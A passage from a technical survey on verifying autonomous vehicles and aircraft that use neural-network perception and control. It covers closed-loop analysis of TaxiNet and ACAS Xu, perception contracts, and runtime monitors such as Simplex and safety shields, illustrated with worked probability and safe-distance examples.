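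Robustness proofs, which cover small changes to each pixel, do not fill this gap. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, such a proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered version the proof covers. A moving shadow can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a photograph taken a minute later may fall far outside the range of the proof.

### Searching the system and the classifier separately

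Dreossi and colleagues look for failures without modelling every possible image. In their main case study, a car with automatic emergency braking must avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, which it approaches at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. They simulate the car with an image classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. The fault lies elsewhere if the car crashes with the perfect classifier, and the classifier doesn't matter if the car stops even when it is always wrong. The remaining starting conditions form the "region of uncertainty". Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, so only starting distances beyond that can fall in this region.

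They then test the real classifier on images relevant to that region. They make the images by placing a car on a picture of a desert road and varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. With 1,000 evenly spread samples, they found that AlexNet, an image classifier, often missed cars in the middle of the road.

Combining the two searches found cases where the whole system failed to prevent a crash, for instance at 25 mph and 40 metres with a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road. Other misclassifications were harmless. At 28 mph and 50 metres, the car still avoided the obstacle. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, where the system relies on radar. Testing the classifier alone would not have separated the harmful mistakes from the harmless ones.

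Each crash shows that the simulated system fails with that image. The search proves nothing about the other starting conditions, because even the boundaries of the region come from sampled simulations. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that a verifier could turn the scheme into a proof by proving the two extreme versions safe and covering the region between them. Such a proof would also have to show that being wrong every time is the worst a classifier can do. That claim is plausible for a brake, but a steering system might cope with a constant error yet lose control when right and wrong answers alternate. The search provides no evidence about rain, a lorry or a different road.

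### Replacing the camera with measured error rates

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network together with a table of error rates. They sort the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and count how often TaxiNet chooses each class for 11,108 labelled images. The rates for the heading are:

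| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Such a table is a *probabilistic abstraction* of perception. A tool called PRISM combines it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network does not affect this calculation.

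The probability of failure within the first two decisions can be calculated by hand from the published rates. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns right with a probability of about 27%, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly reports a left heading. This puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. The controller then turns right again with a probability of about 3.7%, and the model counts this second turn as exceeding 35 degrees. The probability of failure is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. This is not an estimate for a real aircraft, because each turn in the model changes the heading by a whole class.

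PRISM's proofs rely on the table, which is an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. They also calculated confidence intervals, but the tool they used for this could handle only four time steps within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 in less than 0.1 seconds. The intervals also don't account for errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet mistook none of the 2,101 left-heading images for right-heading ones, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.14%, which is too high to treat as zero in an analysis of rare accidents.

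A single table can also hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They also calculated the worst-case probability of leaving the safe region within 40 time steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the line and heading straight. This probability was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. The pooled data gave 31%, which overstates the risk about tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark.

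Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk without knowing the order of the conditions in advance. They look for a property of the aircraft's probable positions that every stretch of taxiing preserves, similar to an invariant. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most ε, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a 1% risk per stretch, the bound after ten stretches is 9.6%. The result covers any mixture of bright and dark stretches, but not snow, for which there is no table.

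Peper and colleagues replace each error rate with a confidence interval. They conclude, with a certain confidence in the data, that the probability of a safe run is at least a certain value. For a new environment, they collect more images and estimate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals. This directly addresses changed conditions, but they summarize these estimates by their median, so half of the states may do worse. The probability that all states stay within their intervals may be lower than even the lowest estimate. If each of 100 states independently had a 99% probability of staying within its intervals, the probability that all did would be only 37%.

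### Errors that come in runs

Many systems act only when several images agree, so the risk depends on whether errors occur together. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) gives example requirements for a network that detects airport signs. The network must detect at least 95% of signs, the camera must deliver at least ten images per second, and the network processes each image separately.

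Suppose such a network misses a sign in 5% of images and the aircraft is in danger only if it misses the sign in three successive images. The table shows the probability of this for three given images. The average error rate is 5% in every row:

| How errors occur | Three images all wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| After a wrong image, the next is wrong 80% of the time | 3.2%, or 1 in 31 |
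| 81% wrong on the 5% of trips with poor light, 1% wrong on the others | 2.7%, or 1 in 38 |

The first row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, and the second is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8. In the third row, errors are independent within each trip, but almost all the risk comes from the few dark trips, where the probability is 0.81³, or 53%. If the tests establish only the average rate, we can conclude only that the probability is at most 5%.

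In the 100 images the camera takes over ten seconds, the probability of three errors in a row at least once is about 1.2% if errors are independent, and about 50% with the pattern in the second row. The second row is closer to what an engineer should expect, because at ten images a second, consecutive images usually show almost the same scene. Tests should therefore use whole image sequences from many separate trips, since 10,000 frames from one drive may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

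The same problem affects a safeguard in the TaxiNet study. The software checks each image for signs that the network will misread it, and takes another image if the check fails. About 18% of images fail this check. If failures were independent, ten in a row would occur about three times in 100 million attempts, but in fog all ten might fail for the same reason. Using separate tables for each kind of lighting accounts for some of this correlation, but the tables still treat successive images under the same lighting as independent.

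### An image generator inside the proof

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, keep the control network in the proof and replace only the camera. They train a *generator*, a second network that produces an image for a given state. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. They then connect the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

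For training, they used 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all allowed values of the extra numbers and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of cells it can reach shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starting positions near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out that it would leave the runway.

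The proof covers exactly the images the generator can produce from the allowed inputs. Katz and colleagues estimate how far these are from real images by finding the closest generated image to each training image. A small distance is encouraging but doesn't extend the proof to the training image, because a small change to an image can alter a network's output. One remedy would be to prove the property for all images within that distance of a generated one, but they leave combining the generator with pixel noise to future work. They also reduced the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the limits, so the proof covers fewer images. The comparison with training images doesn't measure how well the generator represents another runway, or the same runway at night.

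Later work has mainly improved the precision of the analysis:

- *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses two time steps together. In a taxiing test with larger cells, this proved safety at three seconds, where single-step analysis failed.
- *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the extra numbers, so each state produces exactly one image. This simplifies the proof but excludes any variation that the state does not describe, such as changing light.
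- *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps such numbers and bounds the images over all their permitted values at every step.

Another option is to calculate images from geometry. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is a constant of the camera. With f = 500, a runway light 2 metres to the side and 40 metres ahead appears 25 pixels from the centre. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses geometric generators to estimate an object's position and orientation. Geometry is a much firmer basis than a learned generator for predicting where things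 appear, but it does not predict glare or a dirty lens.

### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* limits how wrong the estimate may be in each state and environment, with limits tight enough for a proof about the whole system. The proof for the car in the crosswind already uses a simple one: the sensor's error is at most 0.25 units. If a camera and a network replaced the sensor, the proof would still hold as long as they met the same limit. The proof also shows how much error is tolerable. The sensor errors add at most three times the error limit, and the wind adds at most 1 unit, so a controller that computes −2x₀ + x₁ exactly would keep the car on the road with any error limit below two thirds of a unit.

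For real cameras, the evidence that the network meets the contract comes from data. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) constructs contracts automatically from such data and uses them to verify several camera-based lane-keeping systems. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, the true violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.1% still means one violation every 100 seconds on average. The proof does not cover what happens after a violation, so this evidence is much weaker than a limit that always holds.

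Contracts can also identify conditions in which a system should not operate. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied them to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, modeled with six and 12 state variables respectively. Their algorithm uses the data and the safety requirement to narrow the states and environments to those where the contract supports a proof. It also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could exclude those conditions, but only if something on board can detect them.

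During operation, the controller has only an estimate of the state, so it cannot use an error limit that depends on the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* therefore describes how to learn the limit as a function of the estimate. The controller can then keep a larger distance when the estimate is less reliable. The learned limit is itself an estimate, and may be too small in conditions that the training data did not include.

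Unlike a probabilistic abstraction, a contract leads to a yes-or-no result. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract cannot be used to quantify the risk if the network sometimes breaks it. A contract is therefore better when errors have a credible hard limit, and a probabilistic abstraction is better when occasional large errors are unavoidable.

### Proving that keypoints stay in place

Some vision networks produce outputs that are easier to specify than "this is a pedestrian". A keypoint detector marks fixed points on a known object, such as the nose and wing tips of an aircraft, and conventional software calculates the object's position and orientation from them. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a detector with 23 keypoints and about 657,000 parameters on images of a parked aircraft.

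Earlier methods set a separate limit for each keypoint, which can reject harmless errors. Suppose the calculated angle depends on the difference between the vertical errors of two keypoints, and this difference must not exceed 2 pixels. Equal separate limits would have to be 1 pixel each to guarantee this. But if both keypoints are 3 pixels too high, the difference is still zero. Luo and Liu state the requirement for all keypoints jointly, so their method can accept such cases.

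The network produces a map of scores for each keypoint and selects the pixel with the highest score. Luo and Liu over-approximate all the maps that the allowed images can produce. A mixed-integer program searches these maps for a set of highest-scoring pixels that breaks the joint requirement. If there is none, the network is robust for those images. If the program finds one, the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce those maps.

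They altered the photographs by adding people or vehicles at random places. The table gives the share of cases that the joint method proved, with the share that passed 100 random tests in brackets:

| Tolerance | One object beside the aircraft | Four images with objects overlapping it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° rotation; 4, 4 and 20 m position | 99.5% (100%) | 51.6% (100%) |
| Half of that | 99.0% (100%) | 46.8% (100%) |
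| One fifth | 71.6% (100%) | 20.9% (89.0%) |
| One tenth | 10.3% (88.7%) | 1.9% (67.9%) |

For one object beside the aircraft, verification with separate limits succeeded in 47.5% of cases at the widest tolerance and in none at the others. The joint requirement is clearly better, but a tolerance of 20 metres is too loose for many uses, and most cases remain undecided at the strictest tolerance.

The allowed images are also limited to the original photograph, up to four altered versions, and all mixtures of them. Mixing a photograph that includes a person with one that doesn't produces a partly transparent person in the same place, so the proof does not cover the person standing a metre to the left. The largest brightness change was 2 levels out of 255, far less than a passing cloud causes.

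The proof concerns the keypoints. Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to derive the permitted keypoint errors from the position and rotation tolerances, so a guarantee about the aircraft's calculated position would also need a bound on the approximation error. The theorem gives no guarantee for an image outside the set, even one of the same aircraft.

### Systems that contain foundation models

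A foundation model is a large network that is trained on broad data and can perform many tasks, such as describing a traffic scene in words. Proving properties of its weights is even less practical than it is for TaxiNet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes instead proving properties of the structured data that the model outputs and of the conventional software that uses this data.

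Under this proposal, the model helps build a *symbolic world model*, an explicit list of objects with their positions, speeds and relationships. It never controls the vehicle directly. An interface contract specifies the units and coordinates, how long each entry is valid, and how to express uncertainty. A pedestrian's entry would include the evidence for the classification and the conditions in which it is reliable. The model may also propose specifications and plans, but other tools must check them before anyone relies on them.

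An engineer could then prove, for example, that the planner always brakes if the list contains a pedestrian within 30 metres. The proof would not show that the list contains every pedestrian. Checking that still requires the perception methods described above, with the same dependence on data. The proposal acknowledges that perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty. It is a research agenda and reports no experiments showing how much safer such a design would be.

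The requirement that a component be able to return "unknown" may be the most immediately useful part. A conventional classifier must assign every image to one of its classes, even when the image is unlike anything in its training data. If the component can return "unknown", a proof can cover what the planner does next, such as slowing down. Engineers would still have to measure how often the model returns "unknown" when it should, and how often it does so on an ordinary road, because a car that slows down for every unclear shadow may be safe but would be impractical to use.

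## Monitors and fallback controllers at run time

For a large vision network, or one that engineers retrain every month, a proof about the weights may be impossible or soon out of date. Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and put a small piece of conventional software, a *runtime monitor*, between the network and the plant. The monitor checks each command and overrides any that could lead to an accident, so engineers only have to prove that the conventional software is correct.

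### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit it to Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems and to update controllers while the system was running. It has three parts:

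- an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee and may contain a network
- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify
- a switching rule, which decides which of the two controls the plant

The fallback doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. A car's fallback may only be able to brake.

Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. For the motorway car, they can use the formula that ModelPlex derives from the safety proof. Prebet and colleagues describe VeriPhy, a tool that turns such a formula into verified code whose machine arithmetic is also verified. The rule must also cover the return to normal operation. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the advanced controller regains control once the system is safe and stable.

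### Shields

A *shield* restricts the network to safe actions instead of handing control to another controller. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the network's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Many networks score every possible action, so the post-shield can substitute the highest-scoring safe one.

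Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s. With the braking and reaction times used earlier, accelerating at 2 m/s² is safe only if the gap is above 48.4 metres, and holding speed is safe only if it is above 35 metres. The network ranks accelerating first, then holding speed, then braking.

With Simplex, the monitor rejects the acceleration and the fallback brakes. If it brakes at 5 m/s² until the next decision a second later, the car slows from 30 m/s to 25 m/s. A shield also rejects the acceleration but accepts the network's next choice, so the car stays at 30 m/s.

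Both responses are safe, but they produce very different driving. If the car in front keeps its speed and the network keeps outputting "accelerate", the shielded car follows steadily at 40 metres. If the fallback returns control to the network at every decision, the car that uses it speeds up whenever the monitor allows and ends up braking hard for two seconds in every seven. A stricter rule for returning control would prevent this, but the fallback would drive for longer.

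### What someone has to prove

Bansal and colleagues list the assumptions behind their safety theorem. The check must never approve an unsafe action. There must also be a set of states, including the initial state, in which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set. Finally, the system must stay within the conditions for which these statements hold.

They state the second condition only for the fallback's actions, but the check must also impose it on the network's actions. Otherwise an approved action could take the car to a state in which the fallback can't keep it safe. In the example, braking immediately would be safe at any distance above 5 metres, so a monitor that tested only whether the fallback works now would let the car accelerate when the distance is 40 metres. If the car in front braked hard during that second, the rear car would need 43.4 metres more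 than the front car to stop, but there are only 35 metres between the bumpers.

If the model has finitely many states, a program can calculate the required set by working backwards. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying between buildings on a grid while the wind may push it off course. The program starts with a list of the cells that contain buildings. It then adds every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a listed cell, whatever the drone does, and repeats this until no more can be added. The remaining cells are safe, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the drone among them. The calculation time grows in proportion to the size of the model. Current methods can handle billions of states, though a realistic model may have far more.

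When no action is certain to be safe, a *probabilistic shield* can permit an action if the risk of an accident within a fixed number of steps does not exceed a limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If the limit is 10% over four steps and one action carries a 10% risk each time, the shield permits that action at every step, because the system could still avoid any further risk. A network that chose it four times would have a 34% chance of an accident. An assessor should therefore ask whether a stated limit applies to each decision or to the whole trip.

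The switch must also happen in time. The 35 metres needed to hold speed include a reaction time of one second. If sensing, checking and braking take half a second longer, the car needs 50 metres, and the shield would have to brake at 40 metres. A monitor that checks every command before the plant receives it can slow the system down, while one that runs in the background detects errors later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests basing the switch on reachability calculations fast enough to run during operation.

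### The ASMETA enforcer on the motorway

Two solutions to the ABZ 2025 motorway challenge are monitors. The enforcer by Bombarda and colleagues follows rules written in the specification language ASMETA. It uses the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model that assumes the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts, then brakes. If the gap is no larger than this distance, the enforcer outputs "slower". If the gap is much larger, for instance by 70%, it outputs "faster". Otherwise, it keeps the network's choice.

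These rules intervene more often than the fallback in the example. If the car's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the safe distance between bumpers is 43.4 metres. The actual gap is 35 metres, so the enforcer brakes even if the network proposes holding speed, which would be safe.

Since their proof covers only the enforcer's commands, Bombarda and colleagues relied on simulation to find out whether the rules prevent collisions, using both ordinary agents and agents rewarded for crashing. The table shows the results for one decision per second, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds in each row:

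| Agent and road | Enforcer | Crashes | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one lane | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| | Brakes | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| | Brakes and accelerates | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Ordinary, three lanes | None | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| | Also keeps right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Rewarded for crashing, one lane | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| | Brakes and accelerates | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
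| Rewarded for crashing, three lanes | None | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| | Also keeps right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

They repeated the tests with two decisions per second. Of the 210 crashes without an enforcer, 200 came from the agents rewarded for crashing, which crashed in every run. These results are good evidence that a monitor can work with a terrible network, but they exaggerate the benefit for a normal one. The fairest comparison is the ordinary agent on three lanes, which crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the enforcer and in none of 100 with it.

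The braking rule alone reduced the distance the ordinary single-lane agent travelled by 8%. Adding the acceleration rule increased the distance by almost half compared with no enforcer, but the rules then overrode two fifths of the network's decisions. When the single-lane agent was rewarded for crashing, the enforcer changed 51 of 100 actions in every run. That agent always tries to speed up, so the car probably alternated between speeding up and slowing down, much like the car with the fallback in the example.

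For the ordinary agent on one lane, a run took 11.3 seconds of computing time without an enforcer and 14.1 seconds with the braking and acceleration rules, of which the enforcer used 2.4 seconds. In the slowest configuration, the enforcer used about 30 milliseconds of the half second available for each decision. These times are averages on an ordinary PC, but a safety argument needs the longest possible time on the car's own hardware.

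The enforcer has other gaps. It does nothing while the car is changing lanes. It also treats the right-hand lane as free if no car is ahead in it, so it could order a lane change in front of a faster car coming from behind. Because of the mismatch in the supplied simulator, the command "slower" may not slow the car immediately.

### Checking the next second with a model checker

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, built a shield for the same challenge. At every decision, the shield copies the current traffic into a formal model and checks the network's actions one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. For each action, a model checker searches for a way the safety rule could be broken before the next decision. The car carries out the first action for which the search finds no violation. The search finishes quickly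 because it starts from the actual situation and covers only one decision period.

Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency. They judged efficiency by the distance travelled and by how often the shield approved requests to speed up or move right.

But their safety rule is weaker than the safe-distance condition. It requires a time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) of at least two seconds. Two cars travelling at the same speed satisfy this at any distance, even a metre apart. If the rear car in the 40-metre example accelerates while the car in front brakes at 5 m/s², after a second the gap is 31.5 metres and the closing speed is 7 m/s. The time to collision is then 4.5 seconds, so the shield would allow the acceleration, even though the rear car can no longer stop in time by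 braking fully.

Tran and colleagues argue that ensuring safety until the next verification cycle is enough. That is true only if the rule guarantees that a safe action will still exist then, and this rule doesn't. The problem may not show up in the simulator because its cars rarely brake hard.

### Networks that keep changing

The strongest argument for monitors is that their proof doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid after retraining and applies even to a network with a billion parameters. A shield can also protect a system while the network is learning. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a shielded drone never collided during training and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

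A shield that is too strict can hinder learning. In a second demonstration, with wind, shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning and better results than a shield that allowed no risk or no shield at all. The choice of replacement action also affects performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly choose a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, which ignores how well the system will perform later. Their shield compares safe actions by simulating what follows each one.

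A network trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger on its own, so the shield has to stay on after training. Teams should still analyse the network where they can. Prebet and colleagues note that verification can also estimate how often a network chooses unsafe actions, and therefore how often a monitor would have to intervene.

### Whether the monitor can trust its inputs

A monitor that gets its distances from the network's perception will allow acceleration towards a car the network has missed. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector groups lidar points by their geometry, without any learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

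This guarantee limits the car's speed. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the detector would be guaranteed to find an obstacle 0.6 metres high only within 40 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² without delay, the car could stop in that distance from at most 20 m/s. The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away.

Perception Simplex brakes the car to a full stop for any obstacle in view, even one in another lane. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the monitor use the network's estimate of the lanes. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use a learned output only if that output neither affects nor depends on the obstacle detection that the monitor guards.

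This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the two outputs can still share the same inputs. In the driving experiments, one network produces both from the same camera and lidar. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex would still brake, but the newer design might only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues exclude double faults from the guarantee and call the added risk marginal. That risk depends on how often the two errors occur together, and bad light or a dirty lens could cause both.

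### When there is no safe fallback

In a project on machine learning in aircraft, the research cooperative AVSI, whose members include Airbus and Boeing, asked whether Simplex monitors can work for every application of machine learning. Its *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) concludes that the monitors can maintain adequate safety if they detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough, but identifies several situations in which this is difficult or impossible.

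The clearest difficulty for Simplex is a function that only machine learning can perform, because no conventional version can take over. The easiest case is a network that only improves on what conventional software already does, for example by saving fuel. AVSI calls the question of what to do after an alarm the "steering problem" and considers it difficult because the answer is different for every application. A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, restart and wait for instructions, but other systems may only be able to alert a person.

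Whether a fallback is safe also depends on the requirement. Stopping the vancomycin doses prevents an overdose but leaves the infection untreated. Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield if no action meets the requirement, and that the practical solution is to relax the requirement if possible.

Monitors can interfere with one another when a single event triggers several of them, each with its own corrective action, so someone has to show that the combined actions are harmless. AVSI also wants the monitor and the fallback to be independent of the network, including their sensors, power supply and computers.

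For an image classifier used to avoid obstacles, AVSI suggests questions such as these:

- Does only the aircraft's path matter, so that nothing has to identify the obstacle?
- If the classifier misses an object, can the system rely on a backup detector?
- How can anyone express the properties that the classifier should have, and how much test data does a statistical property need?
- Can a monitor for the classifier be both effective and efficient?

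The third question is particularly hard for a monitor. It can't use a requirement to classify 93% of images correctly to determine whether the current answer is right. Letting several networks vote doesn't solve this, since nobody knows how to ensure that they fail independently. AVSI's alternative is to check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from every object, however the classifier labels it. The position reports that other aircraft broadcast may be enough to check their distance, but the monitor still needs a trustworthy detector for objects that broadcast nothing.

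## Posing and judging a challenge in avionics

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible collision between two aircraft and advise how to avoid it. ACAS Xu directs unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, while other members of the family direct pilots to climb or descend. Researchers have repeatedly verified neural networks based on early versions of these systems, but several of the proofs, though correct, do not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

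### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X divided the possible encounters into a grid of states. They then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from the end of an encounter, to score every advisory in every state. Each score includes the expected penalty for what may follow, such as a collision or an unnecessary alarm. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advisory with the best score.

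The resulting table is very large. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that a network trained to reproduce the scores needs much less memory. For ACAS Xu, it needed about 1,000 times less. But the network also computes its own scores for all the states between the table's entries, so engineers can't check all its scores entry by entry as they can with the table.

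The compressed ACAS Xu has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 units and receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

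In 2017 the solver Reluplex checked properties of these networks one at a time. One property requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days, but the best current tools need at most about two minutes per check.

Such a property concerns one run of one network. It doesn't specify which network takes over a second later, or whether the aircraft turns fast enough to get out of the way.

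### Collisions in the closed loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses all 45 networks together with the switching between them and the motion of both aircraft. The analysis favours the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

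The method first rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so a computer can run the networks on each relevant input instead of reasoning about their weights. It then works backwards from collisions. For each group of collision states, it calculates where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under each command, and keeps only the states in which the networks give that command. It stops when no states are left or when it reaches a state where an encounter could have started.

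With speeds rounded to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 groups to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. Three of them show different faults:

- A fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to escape. A property that only requires a turn would hold here.
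- An intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system turns the aircraft back into it.
- A few seconds before a collision, the command changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, although both values describe the same direction. The way the software represents angles may therefore have caused the collision.

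Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average of 17 runs in each batch of 1.5 million ended in a collision. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million runs. The fastest aircraft to collide in any same-altitude simulation was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

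The tail chase also shows a weakness in the usual measure for these systems, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can prevent far more collisions than it causes and still steer a particular aircraft into one.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. It covers only the version of the system with rounded inputs, so an operator would have to install that version for the proof to apply. They suggest that rounding could help with certification, because the system then behaves like a large lookup table without using as much memory.

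The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second close 2,200 feet in that time, but the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. This gap doesn't affect the collisions that the search found. But those collisions concern an early prototype, and they don't show whether the original table has the same faults.

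### VerticalCAS in the closed-loop competition

Some of the ACAS X systems were not public, so researchers built open-source imitations. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes one of these, VerticalCAS, as a notional example. Every second, VerticalCAS gives a pilot one of nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" through "do not descend" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. A near mid-air collision means less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation.

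In the 2026 competition problem, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards the intruder's altitude. The two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. After each of the next ten seconds, they must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot does within certain limits. A pilot who receives a first advisory to climb, for instance, may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared.

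Sasaki and colleagues allow tools that cannot handle all these choices to fix one. The tool may always take the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together. An earlier tool, VenMAS, handled every choice by encoding them in a mixed-integer program, as Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, describe. Its results make it possible to see what the simplification costs:

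| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration, 2026 | Worst acceleration, 2026 | Every choice, VenMAS 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
| −25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| −28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both 2026 versions, and JuliaReach analysed only the middle one. Their results agree in every case, and no case took more than 0.4 seconds.

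The second row shows the problem with choosing one pilot. VenMAS found a run in which the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the pilot always accelerates upwards at g/4. After one, two and three seconds, the separation is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, so the property fails. If the pilot accelerates at 7g/24 instead, the separations are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet. The proof for the middle acceleration is correct, but it covers only one pattern of behaviour. With three choices in each of ten seconds, the original property covers up to 59,049 patterns for every starting state.

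The worst-acceleration version is better, but it isn't equivalent to the original either. It picks the acceleration that does the most harm in the next second. A different acceleration could lead the networks to give worse advice later. The version's results happen to match those of VenMAS here, but an assessor can't assume they would match for other starting states.

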